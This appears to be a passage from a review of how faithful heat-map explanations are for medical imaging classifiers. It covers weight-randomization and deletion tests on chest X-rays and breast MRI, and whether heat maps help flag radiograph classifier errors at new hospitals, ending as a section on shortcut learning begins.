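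The Copenhagen trial measured how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, as Babic and colleagues want trials to do. Validation of the model alone had suggested a benefit, but the trial showed that there was no benefit in practice. The trial could not show what to change. That requires finding out how users interpret the output, and Babic and colleagues propose letting users request the model's answers for altered inputs. LIME does something similar automatically, but it shows users a summary fitted to the answers. Under the proposal, users would see the answers themselves, so no summary could misdescribe them, although users would still have to decide which changes to try and what the answers mean.

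Some decisions call for reasons, however accurate the model is. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm that predicts kidney damage and so determines who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. A patient who is refused can ask what rule was used, and "the model is 95% accurate" does not answer the question. A heat map or a SHAP list would provide an approximation of the rule, made after the fact. In such cases Babic and colleagues want an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

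## Testing whether heat maps depend on the model: chest X-rays and breast MRI

Researchers can test whether a heat map is faithful to the network without deciding what the map means. They can destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes, or remove the parts of the image the map marks as important and see whether the network's output changes.

*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) put eight heat-map methods through four tests on chest X-rays, and none passed all four. The 2020 manuscript version, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, gives the detailed scores.

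Arun and colleagues used two collections of chest radiographs. One held 10,675 images, some of which showed a pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. The other held 14,863 images, some of which showed pneumonia. Each pneumothorax was outlined exactly, and each pneumonia was marked with a rectangle. For each disease, they trained two networks of different design, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. They measured accuracy by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The networks scored between 0.889 and 0.936, so the heat maps came from networks that worked reasonably well.

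Two of the eight methods were the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Among the other six, SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the image. Smooth IG combines integrated gradients with SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. XRAI divides the image into regions and highlights those with the most attribution from integrated gradients.

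### Finding the disease

To test localization, Arun and colleagues measured how well each map picked out the pixels inside the outline or rectangle. Their score combines precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside) with recall (the share of the diseased area that is highlighted) over all possible cut-offs for what counts as highlighted. A map that highlights exactly the diseased area scores 1.

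They compared the maps with two benchmarks. The lower one was an average mask, the same for every patient, made by overlaying all the outlines or rectangles from the training and validation images. The higher one was a network trained to find the diseased area itself.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map (Smooth IG) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
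| Network trained to localize | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask. For pneumonia, the average mask, which shows where the disease usually appears, located it better than a Grad-CAM map of the patient's own radiograph. Arun and colleagues recommend using networks trained for localization to locate disease, and their results support this.

The figures are weaker evidence about faithfulness. A network may detect a pneumothorax by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, and much of the tube can lie outside the outline. A map that marked the tube would then be faithful but score badly. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. To avoid it, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training images, so that they know what the network uses.

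Networks with random weights cannot diagnose anything, yet SmoothGrad and Smooth IG located pneumonia better with the random network than with the trained one. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, training made no significant difference.

### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had turned this comparison into a general test:

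1. Make a heat map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until none of the learned weights are left.
4. After each replacement, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They ran the test on networks that recognise everyday objects, handwritten digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, however much of the network was randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once.

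This can happen with an image of four pixels with brightness (0, 0, 5, 0) and a linear model with weights (3, 1, 2, 4). For a linear model and a black starting image, integrated gradients multiplies each brightness by its weight, which gives (0, 0, 10, 0). Random weights of (−1, 2, −4, 1) give (0, 0, −20, 0). If the software displays absolute values and scales its colours to the highest one, the two maps are identical, because the display removes the differences in sign and size. Any nonzero weight on the third pixel would produce the same map.

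Adebayo and colleagues also compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Some of the heat maps closely resembled the edge detector's output. On a chest X-ray, the edges include the ribs, the border of the heart and the rim of a collapsed lung, so a map of edges could easily be mistaken for a medical explanation.

A companion test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, even for a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

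Arun and colleagues used the layer-by-layer test on InceptionV3. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and gives 1 for identical ones and 0 for no resemblance. A method passed if the map from the fully random network resembled the original less than the trained network's maps for two different patients usually resemble each other.

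Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed for both diseases. XRAI and integrated gradients failed for both, and the other three methods failed for pneumothorax only. Some results were very close. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed with a similarity of 0.430 against a threshold of 0.435, and the plain gradient failed with 0.250 against 0.239. Both margins are far smaller than the spread of the scores. XRAI failed clearly, at 0.814 against 0.631. Although it located disease best, it produced much the same heat map when the network's weights were randomized. This may be because XRAI divides the image into regions, whose borders can follow the anatomy whatever the network has learned.

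### Why noise passes the test

A heat map that stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced cannot show what the network learned. A map that fails this test therefore can't be used to explain a diagnosis or find a fault in the model, though it may still be of some use as an enhanced picture.

The conclusion is less certain when only some layers are random. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues point out that if the lower layers do not respond to a patch of background, the upper layers cannot either. A faithful map should therefore not highlight that patch, whether or not the upper layers are random. They also randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, a network with connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. Its outputs stayed largely the same, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Arun and colleagues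 based their verdicts on fully random networks, which avoids most of this problem.

The task also affects whether a method passes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these images, and guided backpropagation's maps marked the correct object. The difference in task may help explain why guided backpropagation failed in Adebayo's experiments and passed in Arun's, although it again passed only narrowly on pneumothorax, at 0.355 against 0.359.

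A pass proves much less than a fail. Binder and colleagues show that SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that coloured pixels at random would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. Plain gradients are noisy, and Binder and colleagues think that this partly accounts for their good results.

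Even without noise, the test can show that the map changed, but not that the original map was right. Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. On this measure, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both when the weights are randomized.

### The same radiograph, another trained network

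Developers retrain their models, and a new version can be as accurate as the old one but have quite different weights. If its heat map then highlights different areas of the same radiograph, a radiologist who has learned to read the old maps has to learn to read the new ones. Arun and colleagues tested repeatability by comparing maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3, and reproducibility by comparing maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. They set the pass mark at an SSIM of 0.5, halfway between no resemblance (0) and identical maps (1).

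For pneumothorax, repeatability ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two networks trained to outline the disease agreed at 0.976. No method reached 0.5 for reproducibility. Results were better for pneumonia, where XRAI scored 0.836 for repeatability and 0.754 for reproducibility.

The next table gives the diseases for which each method passed. For localization, a pass means beating the average mask.

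| Method | Localization | Random weights | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| SmoothGrad | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| Integrated gradients | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Smooth IG | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| Grad-CAM | neither | both | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| XRAI | both | neither | both | pneumonia |
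| Guided backpropagation | neither | both | pneumonia | neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | neither | both | both | pneumonia |

A faithful map can still have a low repeatability score, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful maps of them would then differ. Grad-CAM's coarse grid, only 10 by 10 cells in these networks, also lowers its score, because a change in one cell alters a large block of the map.

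A map that ignores the network, such as the output of an edge detector, would get a perfect repeatability score of 1, so a high score does not prove faithfulness either. XRAI seems to have benefited from this. On pneumothorax, its maps resembled those from the network with random weights (0.814) more than those from the second trained copy (0.643). Repeatability is therefore useful only in a map already shown to depend on the network.

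### Removing what the map marks

Perturbation tests change the image but not the network. In a deletion test, software ranks the patches of an image by heat, removes the hottest first and records the network's score after each removal. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so the area under the score curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the hottest patches first, so a faithful map should produce a large area.

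Take an invented network that gives an image of four patches a cancer score of 0.9. An empty image scores 0.1, and the four patches add 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and nothing. The score then falls as follows:

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Random, on average | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
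| Least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

A map that ranks the patches correctly gets 0.30, and a map that has them backwards gets 0.70. But most networks cannot take an image with a patch missing, so the software has to fill the gap with something, such as a black square. Suppose the network's training images contained no black squares, and its score drops to 0.1 as soon as one appears. Every order of removal then gives 0.9 followed by four scores of 0.1, and an area of 0.20. The backwards map now gets the same excellent result as the correct one, so the test cannot distinguish them.

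Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran into this problem with breast MRI. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their network was a transformer, which divides each slice of the scan into patches and computes weights, called attention, that set how much each patch influences the others. Its three-class accuracy was 57%, and its AUROC for malignant lesions was 0.81.

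The type of network came from *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, in which a radiologist judged whether heat maps marked the right slice and the core of the lesion. Of 150 Grad-CAM maps from an older kind of network, 37 marked the right slice and none marked the core. The radiologist's ratings measure plausibility, whereas Poolpol and colleagues measured faithfulness.

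The comparison covered seven methods. Last-layer Attention shows the network's final attention weights, and Attention Rollout combines the weights from all layers. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR also use gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM, which does not average the gradients.

Each deletion test ran with four kinds of removal. The researchers painted patches black or white, with values outside the range of any test scan, or filled them with the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth kind, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the network so that it plays no part in the computation. Lower areas are better:

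| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All the methods look about as good as a random ranking when tested with black patches, but every method in the table clearly beats it with attention masking. The maps were the same in both cases, so someone who had tried only black patches would have wrongly concluded that Grad-CAM was uninformative about this network. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the problem to the artificial images and extend their criticism to fixed colours in general. Their results fully support this only for black, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also do much better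 than the random ranking with white patches.

A poor test can therefore hide a real difference between maps. This may also have happened in the blurring test on the muscle scans, although the breast study cannot show that it did.

### Other ways to get the ranking wrong

Poolpol and colleagues found that a second pitfall is comparing maps that explain different things. Grad-CAM can explain the score for one class, such as malignant, while last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout produce the same map whatever the class. A deletion test measures the fall in the score for a single class, so it favours maps made for that class.

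To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random ranking's 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout's rose from 0.336 to 0.409, almost the same as Last-layer Attention's 0.407. Much of the two leaders' advantage had come from producing a separate map for each class. This is a legitimate advantage if a doctor wants to know why the network predicted "malignant", but it does not show that gradients explain predictions better than attention does.

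Which method came out ahead also depended on smaller choices about scoring. Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead when only the first 30% of removals counted, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so it is safest to treat the two methods as about equally good. Their maps of scans without a lesion were noticeably different, however, so maps that a radiologist would interpret differently can do equally well on the same test.

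Maps that looked equally plausible could also come from methods with very different scores. In one malignant case, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, yet their methods' scores differed widely. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a similar split in a study of lymph-node images published in *Diagnostics*. A variant of Grad-CAM agreed best with pathologists' annotations, while SHAP did best on a perturbation test.

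One remedy for artificial images is to retrain the network on images with patches removed, so that it adapts to the gaps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the position of a gap can then reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the software removes it. The retrained network can still classify the image from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. The same could happen with chest X-rays if the task were to identify which lung had collapsed.

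Rong and colleagues propose filling the removed areas so that their shape is hard to recognise. They found that this made rankings more consistent and retraining unnecessary, which reduced computation by up to 99%. Filling the areas this way does not completely remove the influence of their shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred finished heat maps without using the network again, and the maps' scores on this test improved in most comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about the network, so the improvement must have come from the shape of the removed areas.

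### From a tested map to a claim about the model

A heat map should pass at least a weight test and a removal test before anyone interprets it, because each test catches maps that the other can miss. Noise passes the weight test, but it does no better than a random ranking when software removes the patches it marks. A map of edges may do well on the removal test if the disease has sharp edges, but it stays the same when the model's weights are randomized. A map must pass both tests by a clear margin, unlike Grad-CAM's 0.005 on pneumothorax, and the removal test should use more than one kind of replacement for the removed patches. Correct localization should not be a requirement, because a faithful map of a bad model should mark the wrong place.

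Grad-CAM comes closest to meeting these requirements in these experiments. But Arun and colleagues did not run a removal test, Poolpol and colleagues did not run a weight test, and the two studies used different networks and images. A hospital would have to run both tests on its own model.

Even a heat map that passes both tests only marks locations in the image. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue that such a map is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They define an explanation as a statement in ordinary language that predicts the model's output. It must be open to criticism and stand regardless of who proposed it, and changing its details should spoil its predictions. This addresses the objection that readers supply their own meaning, because a reader who writes that meaning down can test whether it is wrong.

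Schirris and colleagues tested explanations of a published model that estimates the risk from bowel cancer from microscope images of tissue. Earlier analyses suggested that disorganised tumour cells and growth into fat raise the score, and that well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. The researchers moved a small window across the tissue to bring one feature into view at a time, and tracked the score. Fat cells among the tumour cells raised it, as predicted. Healthy glands also raised it, which contradicted the explanation. Immune cells raised it in one example, although they were associated with low scores elsewhere.

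The window always shows real tissue, so the method avoids black squares and other artificial images. But as the window moves, tissue enters on one side and leaves on the other, and either change could have affected the score. Testing several windows with the same feature but different surroundings would make the result more convincing.

To compare whole explanations, Schirris and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o describe 132 patches of tissue and then use each explanation to predict whether the risk model would score a patch high or low. A nonsense explanation about cows and camels gave an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing. The detailed explanation and a much simpler one, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, both reached 0.62. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79 and the simpler one 0.77. Although the comparison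 could identify an irrelevant explanation, it could not show that the extra medical detail was true of the model. GPT-4o may also have misread some of the tissue, which would have made a correct explanation score too low.

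## Using heat maps to catch errors at a new hospital

A chest X-ray model may perform worse at a new hospital than where it was trained, because the patients and machines are different. The hospital has plenty of radiographs but few verified diagnoses to check the model against, so it would have to identify outputs that are probably wrong without knowing the right answers, a problem researchers call failure detection. Radiologists could use heat maps for this by discounting outputs whose maps look absurd, but this works only if maps of wrong outputs usually look worse than maps of correct ones.

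### How often heat maps hit the disease

Saporta and colleagues (2022) measured how often heat maps mark a disease that is really there. They compared seven heat-map methods with human experts on ten common findings, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that two radiologists outlined each finding on radiographs from Stanford Hospital as the reference, and three others then marked the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

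The score came from the pointing game. Software takes the hottest point of a map and counts a hit if the point lies inside the reference outline:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The radiologists chose the point that best represented each finding. Averaged over nine of the findings, their hit rate was 80.1%, compared with 59.9% for Grad-CAM-based maps of a DenseNet-121 network.

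The pointing game is lenient because a map scores a hit when its hottest point is in the right place, even if the rest of the heat is spread across the image. Selvaraju and colleagues criticised it for measuring only precision. Some findings are also easy to hit by guessing their usual location. Gosai and colleagues laid a grid over each radiograph and asked GPT-4 which cell best showed a given finding. For an enlarged heart, it consistently chose cells in the centre, and it was right 89.1% of the time because the heart is there.

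Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much position alone contributes to localization scores. He turned each heat map into a box, then kept its size but shifted it, placed it at random or put it in the middle of the image. On the Stanford radiographs, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM beat the best of these relocated boxes for only two of eight findings, while radiologists did so for four to seven. Part of a good localization score can therefore come from anatomy that is much the same in every patient.

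A more basic problem with using the hit rate as an error warning is that calculating it requires an outline of the disease, and a healthy patient whom the network wrongly reports as ill has no disease to outline. A hospital would need a number that it can compute from the map and the radiograph alone.

### Two networks at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested such a number. They trained two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then ran both on 21,834 other radiographs from the NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of a radiograph with a finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 per network.

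Each network flagged a finding when its predicted probability exceeded a threshold that the researchers had tuned on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of these flags were false, depending on the network and the site.

The errors also changed between sites. DenseNet-121 still ranked patients well at Stanford, with an average AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.857 for the same findings at the NIH. But its sensitivity for pulmonary edema, fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, and the transformer detected no edema. This can happen because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If every probability drops by half at a new hospital, the ranking stays the same, but few patients exceed the old threshold.

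To score the heat maps, Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment. Software outlines a region around the lungs and heart on each radiograph, and then computes

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, $E$ is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the whole image gives 1. The division matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tightly framed chest would otherwise collect more heat for no other reason.

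To find out whether a score separates correct flags from false ones, the researchers calculated the AUROC for failure detection. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC}_f = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{false}})$$

Suppose two correct flags have enrichments of 1.8 and 1.5, and two false flags have 1.6 and 1.2. The correct flag has the higher enrichment in three of the four pairs of one correct and one false flag, so $\text{AUROC}_f$ is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a useless score.

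The heat maps were compared with two measures of the network's own confidence. The first was the margin, which is the distance between the network's probability and the threshold on a log-odds scale. The second was how closely the network's probabilities for a radiograph and its mirror image agreed.

### What happened to the three hypotheses

The heat maps were much worse than radiologists at finding disease. On 520 findings that radiologists had also marked at Stanford, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, against 0.888 for the radiologists. These figures count every case equally, whereas Gosai and colleagues average over findings, which may be why the radiologists score higher here than in their paper. For all annotated findings in Hanoi, DenseNet-121's hit rate was only 0.327. For individual findings, its hit rate ranged from 0.964 for enlarged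 hearts at the NIH, where Qiu's relocated boxes score perfectly, to 0.053 for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi.

Chapagai and colleagues set out three hypotheses before the analysis. The first was that heat for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. This was partly true for DenseNet-121, whose enrichment fell for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. Yet the median over all findings barely moved, from 1.60 to 1.59 at both sites, because the mix of findings had also changed. A hospital that monitored only the overall median would have missed these drops. For the transformer, enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others, so the hypothesis failed.

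They also expected correct flags to have higher enrichment than false ones. If this were so, a heat map concentrated on the chest would be some evidence that the diagnosis was right. The last hypothesis was that enrichment would improve error detection at new hospitals when added to confidence. To test it, the researchers fitted a formula on half of the NIH test patients:

$$s = \sigma\big(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \hat m + \gamma_2 \hat g + \gamma_3 \hat E\big)$$

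Here $\hat m$ is the size of the margin, $\hat g$ the disagreement between the radiograph and its mirror image, and $\hat E$ the enrichment, all put on a common scale. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. They fitted the formula with and without $\hat E$ and compared the two on the other NIH patients and at the new sites. The results for flags were:

| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to the formula |
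|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and even there the margin was better. Adding enrichment to the formula never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

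Grad-CAM passed the randomization test for both networks, so the heat maps were useless for some reason other than ignoring the network. Grad-CAM explained the transformer poorly, often producing maps spread almost evenly over the image, but this does not fully explain the failure. When the researchers repeated the analysis with LIME and SHAP on up to 500 radiographs per site, the transformer's scores stayed between 0.470 and 0.544.

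### Why the relation reversed in Hanoi

Adding enrichment worsened DenseNet-121's results in Hanoi, although enrichment alone was informative there. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often false, so the fitted formula gave enrichment a small negative weight, −0.071. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, so the formula lowered the scores of flags that were more likely to be right. LIME and SHAP enrichment changed in the same direction, from at or below chance at the NIH to above chance in Hanoi.

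Refitting the formula with Hanoi's own labels made the weight positive, at +0.348, but the gain was only 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024. A hospital would have to collect labelled cases to learn whether the relation is positive or negative, and might still see no improvement.

Like enrichment, the mirror-image test transferred badly. Agreement between the mirror images had been mildly informative at the NIH but was no better than chance in Hanoi. The margin alone scored 0.685 in Hanoi, adding the mirror-image test lowered this to 0.669, and adding enrichment lowered it again to 0.646. Any detector that combines several signals can get worse in this way if one of them no longer means the same thing at the new site.

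Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings rather than from the maps. For DenseNet-121, enlarged hearts had a median enrichment of 1.94 at both the NIH and Hanoi. Infiltrations, which are vague patches of density in the lung, had a median of 1.44 at the NIH and 1.33 in Hanoi. The network flagged 195 infiltrations in Hanoi, but only 58 radiographs had one, so at least 137 of these flags were false. When the findings are pooled, false flags with low enrichment make high enrichment look like a sign of correctness, even if it isn't one for either finding alone.

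When the researchers looked at one finding at a time, the relation largely disappeared. Of the 20 combinations of finding and site with enough DenseNet-121 flags for this analysis, enrichment beat chance in only 3, while the margin did so in 14. The median score for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so there was little sign of a reversal. Chapagai and colleagues also name differences in labels and in how the radiographs were taken as possible causes, but their data cannot separate these causes.

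### The map and the score contain the same evidence

For many networks there is a mathematical reason to doubt that a heat map can check the score it comes with. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping for networks that, like DenseNet-121, average their last feature maps (global average pooling) before taking the weighted sum. With $N$ cells per map, the class score is

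$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_u f_k(u)\right)$$

where $u$ runs over the cells and $b_c$ is the bias, a constant that training sets for each class. The sums can change places. Subtracting the bias gives

$$z_c - b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u M_c(u)$$

The inner sum is the class activation map $M_c$. The average of the map is therefore exactly the class score, apart from the bias.

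In the network with two feature maps of two by two cells and zero bias, the class activation map has a 2 in the top left, a 2 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, so its average is 4 / 4 = 1. The feature maps average 1 and 0.5, and their weights are 0.5 and 1, so the score is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, the same as the map's average.

The average of the full map, including its negative values, equals the network's score. When the network had a further feature map that counted against pneumonia, its score was 0.25. The full map for that network has a −3 in the top right corner, and its average is (2 − 3 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 0.25. Grad-CAM drops the −3, so the average of its map would not match the score.

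A heat map of this kind divides the network's score among the parts of the image. If the network mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, the shadow raises the score and shows up as a bright spot on the map. A doctor who treats that spot as confirmation of the score counts the same evidence twice.

This does not by itself explain why enrichment failed, because enrichment, unlike the average, depends on where the heat lies. If the top row of the small map above were the chest, half of the heat would lie inside it and the enrichment would be 1. Moving the lower 2 to the top right would double the enrichment to 2 and leave the score at 1. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge this, and among flags they found almost no correlation between enrichment and the margin. Enrichment did add information beyond the margin, but little of it concerned whether the flag was correct.

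Their explanation is that a confident false flag also needs strong evidence, and that this evidence is usually in the chest too. In DenseNet-121, fewer than 3% of flags had an enrichment below 1, although about half or more of all flags were false. An absurd map may still be a good reason to reject an output, but such maps were far too rare to account for most of the errors. The transformer has no pooling step of this kind, so the identity does not apply to it, but enrichment was just as unhelpful for that model.

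The pattern was different for missed diseases. Among findings that DenseNet-121 did not flag, the missed ones had more concentrated maps than the ones that were truly absent, and enrichment scored 0.221 in Hanoi. A score this far below the chance level of 0.5 is informative if the ranking is reversed. However, the missed findings were mostly near misses, with evidence just short of the threshold, and the margin already captured that. After refitting with local labels, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. This was the best result for heat maps in the study, but it again required labelled cases from each site.

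### What enrichment could not measure

Enrichment measures only whether the heat is on the chest, so a map that marks the wrong lung can score the same as one that marks the lesion. The chest region was large enough to include nearly everything radiologists had outlined, so enrichment could reveal only gross mistakes. A score that checked whether the heat lay where the particular finding usually occurs might work better. Disagreement between explanation methods, which was large, might also be a better signal. However, there is some evidence that finer scores would not help much. Zain and colleagues, whose study Chapagai and colleagues cite, compared heat maps with radiologists' boxes in the Hanoi collection and concluded that overlap is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

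The datasets were public, and their labels differ in quality. Panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi radiographs, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Qiu cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from the NIH collection and one other. For most findings, the share of positive labels that were correct was 10 to 30 percentage points lower than documented. Labels can also omit a disease that is present, so some of the "false" NIH flags were probably correct, and their maps would look like maps of real disease. This could hide a real benefit of enrichment at the NIH, but it cannot explain the poor results at Stanford.

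The study also included no human readers. A radiologist can look at the place a heat map marks and decide whether she sees a lesion there, rather than reducing the map to one number. In the lung-lesion experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists did better with heat maps than with the model's answers alone. The two results are compatible, since a map that does not itself signal an error may still direct a reader to a place that she then judges for herself. Whether she would also do so at a new hospital is unknown, and in a trial with clinicians, explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model. Such studies are scarce elsewhere too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found two that tested explanations on outside data and none that measured their effect on readers or their work.

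### Monitoring confidence instead

Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals base monitoring on the model's confidence. If a hospital in Hanoi had kept only the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the largest margins, the share that were false would have fallen from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

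Simple confidence scores also did well in earlier benchmarks. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods from several research fields and found that the softmax response, the probability a network gives to its top answer, did best overall. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) found in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* that none of the more advanced scores they tested consistently beat it on medical images.

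The other recommendation is to retune the thresholds on a local sample before using the model. For edema at Stanford, this would probably help more than any warning, because DenseNet-121 ranked the patients reasonably well but flagged almost none of them. Retuning requires some labelled local cases, and Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital should use its labels for this and for confidence scores rather than for calibrating heat maps. Changes in enrichment could at most alert a hospital that its radiographs differ from the training data, without showing whether the diagnoses have become less reliable.

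However, confidence is a modest safeguard. Its $\text{AUROC}_f$ for flags was between 0.61 and 0.69, and after the less confident half was removed, about two in five of the remaining DenseNet-121 flags in Hanoi were still false.

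## Finding hidden shortcuts in radiograph classifiers

A network has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Confidence scores cannot reveal this, because such a network can be both confident and correct on every test image from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Heat maps might be more useful for finding shortcuts than for judging single diagnoses, because a developer can test a suspected shortcut before the model is used on patients.

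### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source of an image

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out what the networks had learned. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2021.

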